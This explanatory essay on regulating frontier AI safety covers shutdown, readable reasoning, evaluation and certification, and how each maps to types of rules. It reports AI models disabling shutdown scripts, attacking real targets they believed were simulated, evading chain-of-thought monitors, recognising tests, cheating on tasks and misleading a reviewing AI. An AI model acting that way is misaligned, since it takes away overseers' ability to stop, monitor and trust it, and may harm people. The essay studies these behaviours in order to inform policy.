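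Showing that a model will not interfere with a shutdown is much harder. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown script to finish the problems, even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. In the worst case, a model did so in 97 percent of runs. The rate changed a lot with the wording of the instructions, so it is hard to say whether these models had a general tendency to resist shutdown.

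A model that allows shutdown in every test may still behave differently when the stakes are higher. One solution would be to find out what the model is aiming at, but the Mythos 5 investigation shows how far researchers are from doing this. In July Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It then re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real barely changed the model's behavior until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its July claim was too strong.

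The company could read everything Mythos 5 wrote and examine its internal activity, but it could say only that this activity "weakly suggested" a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. It found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight or pursue a goal beyond its task.

For now, a company can do more to make a model's resistance to shutdown ineffective than to prove that the model will never resist. If the model cannot reach the shutdown controls, the company can turn it off whatever it tries to do. This protection weakens as models get better at breaking into computers, and the company then needs some assurance about the model's own behavior.

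### Reading a model's reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can search it for signs that a model is planning something it should not do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring works compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

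*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that the measure is how much of the evidence of a model's misbehaviour appears in its reasoning. OpenAI tested Astra both when it behaved normally and when it had a reason to evade the monitor. It also measured how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that this score rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 60.9 percent for Astra. A model with more control could more easily leave out whatever the monitor is looking for.

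OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It added that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade them, and that the problem might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. Astra may therefore behave better than its predecessor while giving outsiders less evidence of whether it does.

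Astra passes information through the same parts of its network repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy this design and take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Such a standard would be unusual among the mandates in this history because it would preserve an ability companies already have.

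A model can satisfy a rule that requires only readable reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. The model in the Mythos 5 incident would have done so. It repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, and when Anthropic ran a new monitor on the record of the incident, those claims led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

### When a test gives the wrong answer

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that passed a safety test by detecting it. In September 2015 the EPA announced that nearly 500,000 of them in the United States contained software that detected the official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

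The official test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cheating by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. American regulators already knew that manufacturers might cheat in this way, because seven makers of truck engines had settled similar accusations in 1998. Yet Volkswagen's cars had passed the official test since the 2009 model year.

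Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because the text it learns from includes descriptions of tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on texts that described evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests. A regulator who saw only the scores might conclude that the training had made the models safer in general.

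A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real targets, but Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated when its targets were real. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is "an open research problem".

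A model's measured capability also depends on how testers score its attempts. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed with how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success and 62.5 percent if the testers leave those tasks out. Testers could defend any of these choices, depending on whether they want to know what the model will do or what it might be able to do. A law that applies above a certain level of capability has to specify how to score cheating.

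Road tests solved much of the Volkswagen problem, and some people want to regulate AI the same way. Stoica (2026) argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that nobody can certify in advance how a model will use a tool that does not exist yet. He would treat testing before release as a baseline and rely more on continuous, independent checks of what AI systems do in practice. Stoica has co-founded several AI companies, but his point about new tools is sound. But checks on products already in use come too late to prevent harm that cannot be undone. Monitoring customers' use would also have missed Anthropic's four incidents, which happened during testing.

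### Does mathematics rule out certification?

Some researchers argue that better tests cannot solve the problem completely, because no general test of safety can exist. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads a computer program and decides whether it may run. The program must never perform a forbidden action, never reveal a secret through its output, and eventually answer every request. The first rule alone shows the difficulty. If the program performs the forbidden action, the gatekeeper has proof of a violation, but a million steps without one don't prove the program safe, because it might perform the action on the next step.

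One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach suggested it in 1742, and nobody has proved it. Suppose a program checks one even number after another and performs the forbidden action only when it finds an exception. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so anyone who could certify it would have proved the conjecture. Pérez-Acle proves that if a machine has to be able to check the evidence, no set of rules, however long, can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones.

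Buono (2026) applies a similar argument to AI regulation in *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*, an unreviewed preprint revised in September 2026. He claims to prove that no single method can certify a property that depends on what programs do while always finishing and always being right. He then conjectures that any institution that claims to certify AI safety in this uniform sense is making a promise that is "structurally impossible to keep". He adds that he is not an AI safety specialist, and leaves it to others to find out whether real safety frameworks contain such a promise.

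The main impossibility claim follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Part of Buono's further argument appears to be wrong, though this does not affect Rice's theorem. He says that a list of which programs have such a property can never be compressed much. One apparent counterexample is the property of eventually stopping when given a particular input. To reconstruct the list for the first million programs, someone needs to know only how many of them stop, which fits in 20 binary digits. They could run all the programs at once until that many had stopped, then mark the rest as never stopping. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the list would still have a very short description.

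Neither paper shows that a regulator cannot certify a particular AI system. The theorems concern a method that must work for every possible program, and Buono says that people can certify individual ones. Pérez-Acle also tried his tests on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a time limit also removes the logical obstacle, because an inspector can check any fixed period by simulating it.

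The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. A model with fixed weights and a limit on input length can receive only a finite number of inputs. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try. It is also hard to find methods that avoid trying them all. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites proofs that checking even simple properties of neural networks can become impractical as the networks grow, though it accepts that researchers may solve narrower problems under restricted conditions.

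Engineers can often make certification possible by restricting the system. If an AI agent's only tool is a calculator, an inspector doesn't need to predict what it will write to confirm that it cannot send an email. The Rust programming language's checker similarly rejects some safe programs because it cannot prove that they are safe, and programmers accept this in exchange for a guarantee about the programs it accepts. Pérez-Acle likewise proposes that a gatekeeper use a checkable list of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, without trying to classify every other program correctly.

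A certificate that a system is restricted is useful only while the restriction stays in place. A new version may have different weights or tools, so a regulator would need to repeat the check after each significant update. This could be very often if AI systems start to improve themselves.

### Could AI find the missing techniques?

AI systems may also speed up the research that regulators are waiting for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) on ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, seeking power and complying with disguised dangerous requests. All ten faults already had public tests. Anthropic supported the study.

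For each fault, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received the scores. The agents shared their results and tried again. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see the test questions.

Each method's score combined three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring the hardest test.

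For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for ideas from human researchers.

The comparison with people favored the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The agents had a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

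In a separate experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The agent raised the model's score on simulated conversations to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This matters because developers will need to use less capable models to help make more capable ones safe.

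But the agents had a target to work towards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is harder to judge, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The faults they studied also show up quickly, whereas Anthropic's four incidents happened in runs lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had no test for the behaviour until after the incidents.

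A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating, though an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have had more success.

If these results hold up, a deadline is more realistic for a property that already has a good test, such as refusing dangerous requests. Automated research would help much less to show that a model will not resist control, because the agents would have no trustworthy score to improve. Chen and colleagues also found that agents that worked towards a single test did not produce methods that generalised. Companies would probably have the same problem if a regulator published one fixed test.

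### Which rule fits which property?

The six properties are at different stages, so a single type of rule would suit some of them badly. The table matches each property with a type of rule that would be reasonable in late 2026.

| Property | Type of rule | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Performance standard | Withstand simulated theft at a set level of skill and funding |
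| Refusal of dangerous requests | Standard triggered by a measured capability | Resist experts for a minimum number of hours once a model could give dangerous help |
| Staying within authorised tasks | Performance standard for isolation, safety case for behaviour | Keep risky tests off the internet, and justify the access a model gets |
| Shutdown on command | Performance standard | Stop every copy within a set time |
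| Readable reasoning | Process requirement | Measure it for each new model and explain any decline |
| No resistance to control | Safety case, triggered by a measured capability | Explain why resistance is unlikely or would fail |

Performance standards suit properties that an inspector can check from outside. They can also push companies to develop new technology, since a government could require a level of protection for model weights that no company yet provides and set a deadline for meeting it. The exhaust limits of 1970 worked this way.

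A capability trigger avoids imposing expensive safeguards on models that could not do much harm. Companies already use this approach in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as setting conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. The weak point is the measurement, because a company could avoid the safeguards if the test underestimated its model's capabilities.

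Process requirements are the easiest to introduce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) already explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the European code of practice. A process requirement makes sense for readable reasoning because researchers do not yet know how readable it needs to be, and a series of comparable measurements would help them find out. However, the requirement would not stop a company from releasing a model whose reasoning nobody could follow.

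A safety case is a company's documented argument that its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. The company states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

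In one illustration from Buhl and colleagues, the objective is a chance below one in 10 million a year that a model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The company might use tests and expert opinion to argue that the model cannot cause such an event. Once a model can, the company has to argue that its safeguards would work or that the model would not use that ability. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to make this argument reliably for much more dangerous systems.

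Critics say safety cases can create false confidence, since a company could write a long, persuasive document about a model it does not understand. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent". The advantage of a safety case over a fixed test is that a reviewer can see which step of the argument lacks evidence. In a safety case about resistance to control, that step will often be the claim that the model behaves the same way when it does not think anyone is testing it. A regulator then has to decide whether to refuse permission or limit what the model can access.

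### Rules take years and models take months

NHTSA's automatic braking rule may not take full effect until 2031, 10 years after Congress asked for a standard. Frontier AI changes much faster. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began to release its successor on 3 September. The score for control over written reasoning nearly quadrupled between those two models.

Suppose an agency needs three years to write a test and a leading company releases a major model every four months. The company would release nine models before the test was ready, and the last might have abilities the agency had never considered. Starting earlier would help, but a rule written for the first model could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

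Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the lasting part of a requirement in the law and leaving the test to an agency. The law might require that a company be able to stop every copy of a model, or that experts trying for a set number of hours be unable to get the model's help with a biological weapon. The agency could then revise its methods every few months, keep some test questions secret and retest each major model. If the agency had no suitable test for a new ability, the law could require a safety case and limit the model's access in the meantime.

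An agency that can change its tests quickly has a lot of power over companies, and it needs skilled staff to use that power well. Companies would also be entitled to know what they had to achieve, even if not the exact questions. A court sent the airbag rule back to NHTSA because the crash-test dummy was loosely described, and a dummy is much easier to describe than a test of whether an AI model will accept being turned off.
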